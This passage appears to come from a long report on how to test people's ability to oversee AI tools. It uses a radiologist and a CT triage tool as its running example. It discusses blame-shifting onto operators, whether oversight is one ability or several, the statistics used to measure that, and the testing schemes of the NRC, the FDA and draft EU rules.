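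The workshops are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what works. The participants had little experience with automated grading, did the task only briefly and faced no direct time pressure. Nobody measured whether the new designs helped people catch more errors. An interface that makes the job more pleasant can also make oversight worse. Some participants wanted to discuss grades with a friendly AI character, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias.

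### Drills under normal workload

Unannounced drills can show how much of an operator's tested ability remains under working conditions. The employer plants errors both early and late in ordinary shifts, because attention may decline over a shift, and compares the results with those of an announced test that has the same share of errors.

Suppose radiologists catch 85% of the errors in the announced test, 75% in drills that allow as much time per case as the test, and 50% in drills at the normal pace. Lack of time then explains 25 points of the 35-point drop. The other ten could come from not expecting errors, from low motivation or from worry about the consequences of objecting. The hospital would need interviews and records to find out which.

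A drill can also test the employer. If a radiologist correctly asks the clinical lead to suspend the CT tool and nobody answers for 40 minutes, the radiologist has passed and the hospital has failed. The hospital should record both results, because recording only "failed to stop the system" would blame the radiologist for the delay.

### The moral crumple zone

Testing operators could make it easier to blame them for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

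One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and a pilot wrongly raised the nose until the plane stalled. The pilots made serious errors, and American headlines focused on them. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus planes, and the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus also already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so when the pilots and autopilot failed together, only the pilots could be considered to have malfunctioned.

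A certificate of oversight ability could have the same effect on a radiologist. After a missed bleed, the hospital could argue that the tool met its specification and that the radiologist had proved they could catch such errors. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the technicians could not tell from the machine that anything was wrong. A good score on a detection test would weaken an overseer's claim that they could not have noticed an error, even if the test allowed three times as long per case as the job.

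*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) extends the objection to the law. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research shows that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the systems to frontline staff.

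In Detroit, for example, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green's claim about what people can't do is probably too broad. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and leaves open how far oversight can improve. Even if the claim is too broad, the point about blame still applies wherever an organisation makes someone responsible for catching errors without checking that they can do so under the conditions of the job.

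### Evidence before the system goes into use

Green proposes that institutions prove that oversight works before they adopt a system, and that everyone assume it doesn't until they do. A government agency would first have to justify in a written report that the algorithm suits the decision. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Researchers would begin with members of the public, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring overrides afterwards, for instance for racial disparities. It could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the report.

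*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar demand of anyone who advertises a "human in the loop". It cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It calls for researchers to observe how often people at work override an AI and whether their interventions have any effect.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who can change the system, the staffing and the targets. Its weak point is that it relies on laboratory experiments before adoption, which can leave out the workload and the managers. For example, an agency could show that officials oversee its algorithm well with three minutes per case, then allow them only one minute. The experiments would have to use the planned pace and objection procedure, and the agency would have to repeat them if either changed.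 Public approval also fits a government agency better than a private hospital, which might need to report to a regulator instead.

### When scores expose an impossible job

One reply to Elish and Green is that ability scores can protect operators by showing that nobody could do the job. Suppose the welfare office tests 30 trained officials. They catch 88% of the errors on average with three minutes per case, but only 35% with one minute, when even the best official catches 50%. If the office needs officials to catch 80%, replacing one with another won't help. An official who later misses an error at the one-minute pace has good evidence that the job was at fault. Without the scores, the office could say that a more careful person would have noticed.

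This reply is convincing only if the office tests people at the pace and with the authority they will have at work. It also needs to test enough people to tell whether an official is weak or the job is impossible. If 27 of 30 qualified officials fail, the office should suspect the job, even though it could point to the three who passed. The office must also be obliged to respond to a bad result by hiring more people, slowing the system down or stopping its use. Officials need access to the group's results too, since an employer that keeps them secret can still use an individual's score as evidence against that person.

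The reply fails if the office uses only the three-minute test. Each official then has a certificate that overstates what they can do at work and makes them easier to blame than if they had never taken a test.

High test scores also don't resolve Green's objection to systems that would be unjust even without errors. If a city shouldn't use facial recognition to watch its residents, catching false matches doesn't justify the surveillance. Green argues that effective oversight would make such a system harder to oppose, and good test scores could have the same effect.

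## Whether the abilities are one construct or several

An organisation that certifies someone as a good overseer treats oversight as a single ability. That is safe only if people who do well on a test of one of the four abilities (understanding, detection, appropriate reliance and intervention) also do well on tests of the other three.

### What each answer predicts

Psychologists call a construct reflective when they regard it as a common cause of several test scores. Intelligence is the usual example. If people do well on both vocabulary and puzzles because they are intelligent, the two scores should correlate, and anything that raised intelligence would raise both. If oversight is a reflective construct, radiologists who catch the CT tool's errors should also tend to know its weak spots, resist its bad advice and switch it off in time. Training that improves one of these abilities should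 also improve the others.

If oversight is several constructs, an operator can score high on one ability and low on another, and training should improve some abilities more than others. Practice with missed bleeds would improve a radiologist's detection but do little to shorten the time they take to reach a safe state. The scores could still be related, but not closely enough for one to substitute for another.

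Effective oversight could also be a composite, like a fitness index that combines running speed, strength and flexibility. Psychologists call such a construct formative, because its parts make it up. There doesn't have to be a hidden quantity called fitness that makes people both fast and flexible, so the parts don't have to correlate.

| | One ability | Several abilities | A composite |
|---|---|---|---|
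| Correlations between tests | High, after allowing for unreliable tests | Low to moderate | Could be anything |
| Training in one part | Improves the other parts too | Mainly improves that part | Could do either |
| Leaving out one test | Makes the result less precise | Leaves one ability unknown | Changes what the total means |

The four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues fit the composite view. Oversight needs all of them, but there is no reason to expect a radiologist with a working override button to also be well rested. The comparison with fitness is limited, though, because strong legs can usually make up for stiff joints in a fitness index. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a radiologist with a broken override button can't provide effective oversight, however good their intentions.

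These answers can also be combined. Scores on two sets of seeded errors should agree about who is good at detection, because both sets are meant to measure the same ability, but detection scores don't have to agree with intervention scores, because detection and intervention are different parts of the job. On this view, which seems the most plausible, internal consistency is a sensible check on a detection test but a poor check on a total score for oversight. The total should be judged by whether people who score higher let less harm through.

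The composite view is hard to refute because it is compatible with any pattern of correlations. It also doesn't settle how many tests a hospital needs, which depends on whether operators who do well on one part tend to do well on the others.

### Why a low correlation can mislead

Suppose a group of hospitals tests its radiologists on detection and intervention, and the scores correlate at 0.40. This looks like good evidence of two abilities, because one score accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. But chance affects both scores, and that weakens the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904:

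corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test).

If the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.40 ÷ √0.30, or about 0.73. The abilities themselves would then share about 53% of their variation, and the case for two separate abilities would be much weaker.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If 50 radiologists took both tests, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.14 to 0.61 before correction and from 0.25 to 1.11 after it. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the result is compatible with a single ability and also with two weakly related ones. With 500 radiologists, the corrected interval would be 0.59 to 0.86. Both corrected intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the two reliabilities as known exactly.

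Testing only radiologists tends to lower the correlations between scores, because radiologists have all passed demanding exams and so differ less in ability than people in general. Using the same scans in both tests tends to raise the correlations. A radiologist who happens to find those scans easy will do well on both tests, and the abilities will look more alike than they are.

### How to test whether abilities are distinct

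With more than two tests, researchers can use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that would explain all the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor is, in the simplest case, its correlation with that factor. If the tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for understanding, 0.7 for detection, 0.6 for appropriate reliance and 0.5 for intervention. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways:

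| First pair | Correlation | Second pair | Correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and detection | 0.56 | Reliance and intervention | 0.30 | 0.168 |
| Understanding and reliance | 0.48 | Detection and intervention | 0.35 | 0.168 |
| Understanding and intervention | 0.40 | Detection and reliance | 0.42 | 0.168 |

The products are equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings. A researcher who knows only the correlations can therefore check whether one factor is enough. If detection and reliance correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.42, the last product would be 0.24 and would no longer equal the others, so one factor would not explain the correlations. The two tests would share something beyond that factor, perhaps because both require the radiologist to read scans well.

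Factor analysis usually needs a few hundred people, and it doesn't reveal what a factor is. A single factor might be motivation, or ease with computers. Factor analysis can also split something that researchers had given one name. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, 475 people online answered ten new questionnaire items about complacency, and the items formed two scales, one of which concerned attitudes to using automation to reduce workload. The items measured attitudes, however, and people's behaviour might have divided differently.

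Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published another method, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in 1959. It addresses the problem that two scores may correlate only because the tester obtained them in the same way. The researcher measures each ability by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. For example, the methods could be a test with seeded cases and a supervisor's rating.

| | Detection, test | Reliance, test | Detection, rating |
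|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, test | 0.35 | | |
| Detection, rating | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Reliance, rating | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The two measures of detection correlate at 0.45 and the two measures of reliance at 0.40. This is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the same ability. The correlations between different abilities measured by different methods are only 0.20 and 0.18, which is evidence of discriminant validity. But the supervisor's ratings of detection and reliance correlate at 0.70. This is probably a halo effect, in which the supervisor's general opinion of each radiologist affects both ratings. A hospital that had only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the two abilities were nearly the same.

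Airlines have the same problem when instructors watch pilots in a simulator and rate competencies such as communication, situation awareness and workload management. If one instructor's ratings are highly correlated, it could be because pilots who are strong in one competency tend to be strong in the others, or because the instructor based every rating on a single overall impression. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so listing the competencies separately on a form isn't evidence that instructors can score them separately. An airline could test this by having different instructors each rate a single competency, and by comparing the ratings with the simulator's record.

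Ratings by one person can also be very noisy. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had people rate 120 conversations with a chatbot for signs that the user was thinking about what the AI knew. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.13. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about 16 such raters to reach 0.7. Trained instructors with a clear scale should be more reliable, but an airline would need to check that.

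Experiments can also provide evidence through dissociations, in which a change affects one ability but not another. For example, Bahner and colleagues' training reduced omission errors but left commission errors almost the same. A single dissociation is weak evidence because one of the tests may be less sensitive. If a stop-button drill is so easy that everybody passes, tiredness will appear to affect detection but not intervention. A double dissociation, in which one change affects only detection and another affects only intervention, is stronger evidence because a difference in sensitivity can't easily explain both results.

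Scores that show a double dissociation can still be correlated across people. Lifting weights strengthens the arms and cycling strengthens the legs, yet people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. A hospital therefore needs experiments to decide how many kinds of training to offer, but it should decide how many tests to give by looking at how the scores correlate.

### Attention as a common cause

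The best argument for treating the abilities as one construct comes from the model that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias. They treat the two problems as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. The person's attitudes, the system's reliability and the workload all influence how much attention the person gives to the underlying evidence. With too little attention, the person may not look at the evidence, or may look without taking it in. If the system then fails, the person can make an omission error or a commission error. Each time the system is right, the person has another reason to check less.

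This would explain why some students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment checked every relevant reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. It fits less well with the selective effect of the training. If both kinds of error depended on one pool of attention, practice that made students more watchful for missed faults should have helped at least a little with wrong diagnoses. Perhaps it did, and the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

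The model also covers only part of oversight. It links detection to appropriate reliance, but it gives no reason to expect that a radiologist who pays close attention to scans will know how to restore the reading queue.

General mental capacities could be a broader common cause. EHS Today reports a study by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center, in which 85 students monitored displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. Working memory and the ability to sustain attention were both related to "cognitive lock-up", concentrating on a first failure so long that later ones get less attention. An overseer could have this problem if one misread scan distracted them from a fault affecting the whole queue.

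The evidence on resistance to automation errors gives less support to the idea that the abilities are one construct. In an experiment with older adults, those with better working memory did better when the automation was right, but everyone did badly when it was wrong. In another experiment, working memory didn't predict complacency among younger or older adults who used an automated aid to find targets. Working memory seems to help people do the task but may not help them resist the automation's errors.

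A shared predictor would also have to be strong to make the abilities nearly the same. If working memory correlates at 0.3 with both detection and intervention, and nothing else connects the two abilities, they will correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Showing that one capacity predicts several abilities is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that they are one construct.

### How false alarms and misses affect people

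Much of the experimental evidence that the abilities are separate comes from research on alarms. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert appears, from reliance, the tendency not to act when none does. This "reliance" is narrower than appropriate reliance, which includes both responses and depends on whether the system is right. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors.

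In principle, compliance and reliance should respond to different things. The CT tool in the earlier example flags 95 of 100 bleeds and 90 of 900 clear scans. Suppose an update doubles the false flags to 180. The chance that a flagged scan shows a bleed falls from about 51% to 35%, while an unflagged scan is still clear more than 99% of the time. Radiologists now have good reason to be more sceptical of flags, but no new reason to recheck unflagged scans. If they responded this way, false alarms would reduce compliance without changing reliance.

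*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are independent. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while judging whether a gauge had left its safe range. One group had no help with the gauge, and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

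With the alarm that missed failures, students tracked the target less well, apparently because they were watching the gauge. But when the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms did more harm. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure and also tracked the target worse when the alarm was silent. Because this alarm never missed a failure, they had nothing to gain from watching the gauge while it was silent.

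Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance aren't entirely independent. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are easy to notice and lower people's trust in the whole system. They caution that their results can't rule out a single process. General distrust might produce the same pattern if it grew more after false alarms than after misses and people had to become quite distrustful before they hesitated at an alarm. With about eight students per group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

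Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, concluded more firmly that trust in automation involves more than one process. Their participants looked for enemy targets in a series of images after an aid had given its recommendation. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the kinds of mistakes it made, then compared four models of trust. Only a model with more than one process fitted the results. They call this evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for a single type of task, but it does count against the simplest version of the view that the abilities are one construct.

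Separate processes may also matter when a system gives advice instead of sounding an alarm. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people used a decision aid in a simulated process control task until they depended on it. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group wrong advice and another group none. Missing advice mostly made people slower and reduced accuracy modestly, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

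This is good evidence that wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice, but less clear evidence that two abilities are involved. Someone who has stopped checking would get the wrong answer from bad advice and only lose time when there was no advice, so a single level of dependence could produce both results. Since each person experienced only one kind of failure, the experiment also can't show whether the people who resist bad advice are the same ones who cope well without any.

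### Skill alone and skill with AI

Riedl and Weidmann provide some of the best evidence about differences between people. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. They estimated separate abilities for each person working alone and working with the AI, adjusting for question difficulty. In the CT example, these would be the ability to read scans without the tool and the ability to read them with it.

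A model that separated solo ability from ability with AI predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. In the main analysis, the two abilities correlated at 0.34 (95% credible interval 0.15 to 0.54), so solo ability accounted for only about 12% of the variation in ability with AI. These results appear to be strong evidence that the two abilities are separate.

But many participants had answered only three questions alone. Among those who had answered six, which measured their solo ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), so solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with AI. Those participants could also differ in other ways, but the increase shows how much the apparent distinctness of two abilities can depend on test length. Even at the top of the interval, about 38% of the variation remains unexplained. There seem to be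 two abilities, although they probably overlap more than the overall correlation suggests.

Riedl and Weidmann also found fairly weak evidence of a dissociation. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had did better with it, while their advantage when working alone was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers scored this awareness from the messages, so clear writing might have improved the AI's answers whether or not the user was thinking about what information it had.

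One of their results supports a single construct instead. They estimated people's ability with the AI separately on questions it could answer by itself and questions it couldn't, and the two estimates correlated at 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96). If the same holds for overseers, those who make good use of correct outputs may also be good at handling wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding that some explanations improve one and worsen the other, because a design change can have opposite effects on two abilities that are still correlated across people.

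These participants were answering questions with a chatbot, though, and could ask it to explain or try again, whereas a radiologist can't discuss a flag with the CT tool. A second analysis by Riedl and Weidmann is closer to the radiologist's situation, because people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could only follow it or not. It covers 65,840 answers from 1,621 people and includes the law school test experiment by Gagan Bansal and others. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

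People in this analysis differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their judgement. Their accuracy depended on both, so the ranking of two people could change with the quality of the AI. Suppose one radiologist always accepts a CT tool's result, and another ignores it and is right on 85% of scans. The first looks better while the tool is right on 95% of scans, but the second looks better if a faulty update reduces that to 75%.

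This is a strong reason to measure judgement and deference separately, and it supports the distinction between detection and appropriate reliance. Judgement and deference may still be related, because people with poor judgement may also defer more. None of this research tests whether people could stop a system or undo its actions.

### The dispute over human factors constructs

Some researchers doubt that constructs like these should be used at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise "folk models", everyday ideas that sound like scientific explanations, and use complacency as their main example. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the concept into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

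In the CT case, for example, an investigator might say that a radiologist missed a bleed because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed bleed, the investigator has not explained the miss. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

According to de Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a construct such as workload isn't a statement of fact, so "falsifiability of the construct itself is a meaningless notion". They judged a construct by whether researchers can measure it and use it to predict something.

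Both sides have a point. Complacency can be tested only when it is stated as a claim that could be refuted, such as that people who check less will miss more failures. Testing that claim requires a measure of checking that doesn't depend on the failure, such as Bahner and colleagues' record of which readings students had looked at beforehand. An oversight test answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection if the tester defines each ability by performance on a task rather than inferring it from an accident.

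De Winter compares the dispute with an older one about whether psychologists could measure sensations such as loudness. A British committee of physicists and psychologists, appointed in 1932, concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could add sensations as one adds lengths. De Winter proposes placing measurements on a scale from representational to operational. A representational measurement, such as length, describes a relationship that exists in the world. An operational one, such as a quality-of-life score, is defined by its procedure and is worth having if it predicts well. De Winter puts workload and situation awareness near the operational end.

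If ability scores are judged only by how well they predict, whether oversight is one ability or several depends on whether separate scores predict missed errors or late interventions more accurately than a total score does. That standard is useful to a hospital, but it doesn't explain why people fail, which the hospital also needs to know to help them.

An operational construct is only as good as the procedure that defines it. De Winter found about 30 questionnaires for measuring workload or operator strain, of which the NASA Task Load Index had become dominant. He saw no sign that researchers had steadily improved it, and suspected that it became popular because it was already popular. The same could happen with oversight if one convenient test became the standard before anyone compared it with others. Matthews et al. suggest that workload questionnaires may mainly measure how people see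 themselves, which is only loosely related to how they process a task. Slides from the National Academies similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence on automation, which is behaviour. The correlation between the two is often positive but low.

Situation awareness has the most evidence on whether it predicts performance, and researchers disagree about that too. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Mica Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies with objective measures. The average correlation was 0.46, so it accounted for about 21% of the variation in performance. Endsley and Sasangohar reject a 2022 meta-analysis by Jonathan Bakdash and others, which found only a weak relationship, because it didn't consider which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance.

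Endsley developed one of the main tests of situation awareness, so she isn't a neutral judge. Bakdash and others also criticised her meta-analysis in 2020, arguing that selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates effects. This is a real risk in small studies, because with 20 participants a correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant, so an average of only the significant ones could never be lower than that. Matching measures to the right outcomes is still reasonable, provided researchers choose the matches before they see the data.

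Even the higher estimate leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained, so questions about the reading queue can't replace a test of whether a radiologist notices faults.

### The study that is needed

No published study appears to have given the same overseers separate tests of all four abilities. The evidence suggests several abilities that partly overlap, but it comes from studies of alarms, simulated process control and question answering, and it covers understanding and intervention least. A single study could test all four abilities by combining the methods described above.

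Researchers would recruit about 300 radiologists from several hospitals and test each ability in two ways. They could test detection with seeded errors, both in a test session and in routine work. They could test intervention with drills on a copy of the queue and with a shorter computer task in which the radiologist undoes a tool's actions. Every test would use different scans, and the radiologists would repeat part of each test so that researchers could estimate its reliability.

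If the tests had reliabilities of 0.8 and two of them correlated at 0.40, the corrected correlation would be 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.61, which is precise enough to reject a single ability. In the earlier example, the detection test would need about 60 seeded errors to reach a reliability of 0.8. Intervention would be the hardest to measure well, because 20 drills of up to 30 minutes could take each radiologist ten hours. The shorter computer task might solve this, but only if its scores agreed reasonably well with scores on the drills.

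The researchers would then randomly divide the radiologists into five groups. Four groups would each train in a different ability, the fifth would receive no training, and everyone would take all the tests again. If oversight is a single ability, each kind of training should raise all four scores. If there are four abilities, each trained group should improve mainly on the one it practised. A mixed result is also possible, for example if training in detection improved reliance but training in reliance didn't improve detection.

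Finally, the researchers would run unannounced drills over the following year and compare how well the separate scores and a single total predicted the results. This comparison could support a different conclusion from the factor analysis. If the total predicted the results as well as the four scores did, a hospital could use the total to decide whom to assign to oversight and would need the separate scores only to choose training.

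## Building a test programme from separate scores

Suppose a hospital has tested its radiologists on understanding, detection, appropriate reliance and intervention. It still needs a rule for combining the scores to decide which radiologists may oversee the CT tool. It also needs to know when a bad result is the tool's fault rather than the radiologist's. Regulators of nuclear power and medical devices have dealt with both problems for decades.

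### How nuclear operators get a licence

In the United States, people who run a reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. The operating test combines 10 or 15 short tasks with simulated emergencies, and the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how examiners grade it.

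Applicants have to complete at least 80% of the short tasks satisfactorily, and finishing a time-critical task late counts as a failure. Examiners can also ask follow-up questions and may fail an applicant who did the task correctly but whose answers show a severe lack of understanding. A hospital could likewise fail a radiologist who switched off the tool at the right moment but couldn't explain why.

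In the simulator, applicants work as a crew, but examiners grade each of them separately. Reactor operators get four grades, for diagnosing events, following procedures, operating controls and communicating. Senior operators get six, because they also direct the crew and apply the plant's technical specifications, which limit how it may run. Each grade is a weighted average of three or four rating factors, each of which starts at 3 points. For most grades, examiners deduct one point for an ordinary mistake, two for a significant one (such as triggering an avoidable automatic shutdown) and three for failing a critical task.

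To pass, an applicant normally needs a grade above 1.8 in every competency and may fail no more than one critical task. A high grade in procedures therefore can't make up for a low one in diagnosis. The one exception is communication, where a lower grade is acceptable if all the others are at least 2.0.

Within a competency, though, strengths can still hide a weakness. Suppose a reactor operator makes three ordinary mistakes in recognising abnormal readings, which reduces that factor to zero, but interprets and prioritises the readings perfectly. The grade for diagnosis is

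0.33 × 0 + 0.34 × 3 + 0.33 × 3 = 2.01,

which is a pass. A hospital that graded noticing and interpreting errors as one competency could similarly approve a radiologist who kept overlooking them.

If a crewmate corrects an applicant's mistake, examiners grade the applicant as if the mistake had gone uncorrected. This stops a strong crew from hiding a weak operator, and the same rule would work equally well for radiologists who check scans in pairs.

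The NRC also gives "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ" as an example of a badly written standard. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it. *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026) describes a review of the current examination standards that runs through 2027. The review found that it must be possible both to pass and to fail the limits for critical tasks, and that examiners should document the basis for any time limit. "Switch off the automatic sorting if it fails" has the same flaw as the pump example. Adding a time limit, as in "Switch it off before any scan with a bleed has waited 30 minutes", makes it a standard that a radiologist can fail.

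### Testing the design instead of the person

Before accepting a design, the NRC also requires companies to test the whole control room. In this test, called integrated system validation, crews work through scenarios in a realistic simulator with the displays, procedures and staffing that the plant will have. According to the NRC, the participants should be representative of the plant's staff, so the company shouldn't use its own designers or pick its best crews. The people who run the test must not have worked on the design. Crews train until their performance is stable, but they don't practise the test scenarios.

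The company measures how the plant and crew perform, including the crew's situation awareness and workload. It has to say which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic, used only to help explain a result. If a crew misses a pass/fail criterion, the company has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. In this test, a slow response that could keep an applicant from getting a licence would count against the control room.

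The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a similar approach. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) updates guidance from 2016. The consultancy Research Collective reports that only the definitions, the documentation section and an appendix changed, so the 2016 recommendations on testing should still apply.

Under those recommendations, the manufacturer has people use the device in realistic simulated conditions and perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The tester also asks open-ended questions to check knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. The FDA's example is a clinician who must know never to use a certain device in an oxygen-rich environment. Afterwards, the tester interviews participants about why mistakes and close calls happened. Speed counts only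 if it matters clinically.

There is no numerical pass mark. The manufacturer has to find the cause of each error and judge how much harm it could do. Serious errors that a better design could prevent are unacceptable, and promising more training or clearer instructions isn't enough without new test data.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 10% of radiologists would make a particular mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 makes it during the test. If only 1% would, the chance is 14%. A test of this size is therefore good at exposing common design problems but can't rule out rare ones.

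### A European draft on reviewers

Medicine manufacturing may soon have rules about the people who review AI outputs. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a proposed addition to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. The proposal, still a draft on 4 November 2026, covers AI in work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and would keep generative AI out of such work.

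If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, one clause requires the company to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Another clause requires records and may require the operator to review or test every output. Bhandari describes this as trading some testing of the model for more monitoring of the person.

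The trade is risky if the company monitors only consistency, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. To find out whether the reviewer catches errors, the company would have to include some known ones. A different clause would help by requiring the new process to perform at least as well as the one it replaces, so the company needs to measure how well people do the job before it introduces the AI.

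Bhandari also describes a client that used AI to classify manufacturing problems by seriousness. Reviewers approved each classification because it looked plausible. Comparing a few months of results showed that the tool rated every problem at one site as medium or low, because its training data came from a different type of site.

| Scheme | Who takes the test | What the testers measure | What counts as failure |
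|---|---|---|---|
| NRC operator licence | Every applicant | Short tasks and four or six competencies | A low grade in one competency, or two failed critical tasks |
| NRC control room validation | Representative crews | Plant and crew performance, situation awareness, workload | A missed pass/fail criterion, which the company must resolve |
| FDA device validation | At least 15 people per user group | Critical tasks, knowledge and reasons for errors | Serious errors that a better design could prevent |
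| Draft Annex 22 | Operators who review AI outputs | Training and consistent performance | No pass mark in the clauses on operators |

This division between testing designs and testing people suits the EU AI Act, which gives the manufacturer and the hospital separate duties. The manufacturer could run a validation with representative radiologists, and the hospital could then test its own staff as the NRC tests operators. If most of the manufacturer's participants failed, the hospital would have no reason to start testing its staff.

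### Oversight as a chain

To correct an AI's error, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, interpret it correctly, decide to reject the output and act on that decision. Each step depends on the one before, so

overall success = P(notice) × P(interpret, if noticed) × P(decide, if interpreted) × P(act, if decided).

P stands for probability. Suppose the CT tool misses 1,000 bleeds over several years, and the radiologists' success rates are 0.70, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95.

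| Step | Success rate | Bleeds still on course for correction | Overall success if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice something unusual on the scan | 0.70 | 700 | 0.68 |
| Interpret it as a bleed | 0.90 | 630 | 0.53 |
| Decide to overrule the tool | 0.80 | 504 | 0.60 |
| Correct the report | 0.95 | 479 | 0.50 |

The radiologists correct only about 48% of the tool's misses, although none of their four scores looks terrible. If training raised the first score from 0.70 to 0.85, they would correct 58%. A perfect reporting system would raise the share only to 50%, because most of the losses happen before the reporting step.

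Training radiologists to notice more bleeds has a smaller effect on corrected errors than on detection, though. They would notice 150 more bleeds but correct only about 103 of them, because some would still be lost at the later steps. Before buying a training course, the hospital should compare its cost with the gain in corrected errors, not the gain in the detection score.

The steps in the chain match the four abilities only roughly. Noticing is part of detection, deciding belongs mostly to appropriate reliance, and acting belongs to intervention. Understanding helps with interpretation, but knowing the tool's weaknesses may also make a radiologist look harder in the first place. Improving one ability can therefore change more than one number in the chain.

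The NRC has a similar model for estimating how often crews will fail at a task, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). It covers five cognitive functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out actions and coordination between teams. An analyst estimates an error probability for each function that the task needs, taking account of conditions such as an unfamiliar situation or poor information. IDHEAS also includes the chance that the crew runs out of time:

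probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t),

where P_c is the probability of a cognitive failure and P_t is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. In the CT example, P_c is 0.52. If one response in ten would also come too late, the probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.48 × 0.90, or about 57%.

IDHEAS estimates how likely failure is for a given task under given conditions, so it can't show whether a particular radiologist is competent. A hospital could still use the same approach to find the weakest step before it tests anyone. IDHEAS also includes teamwork, which is useful because none of the four abilities covers whether a radiologist and the clinical lead understand each other on the telephone.

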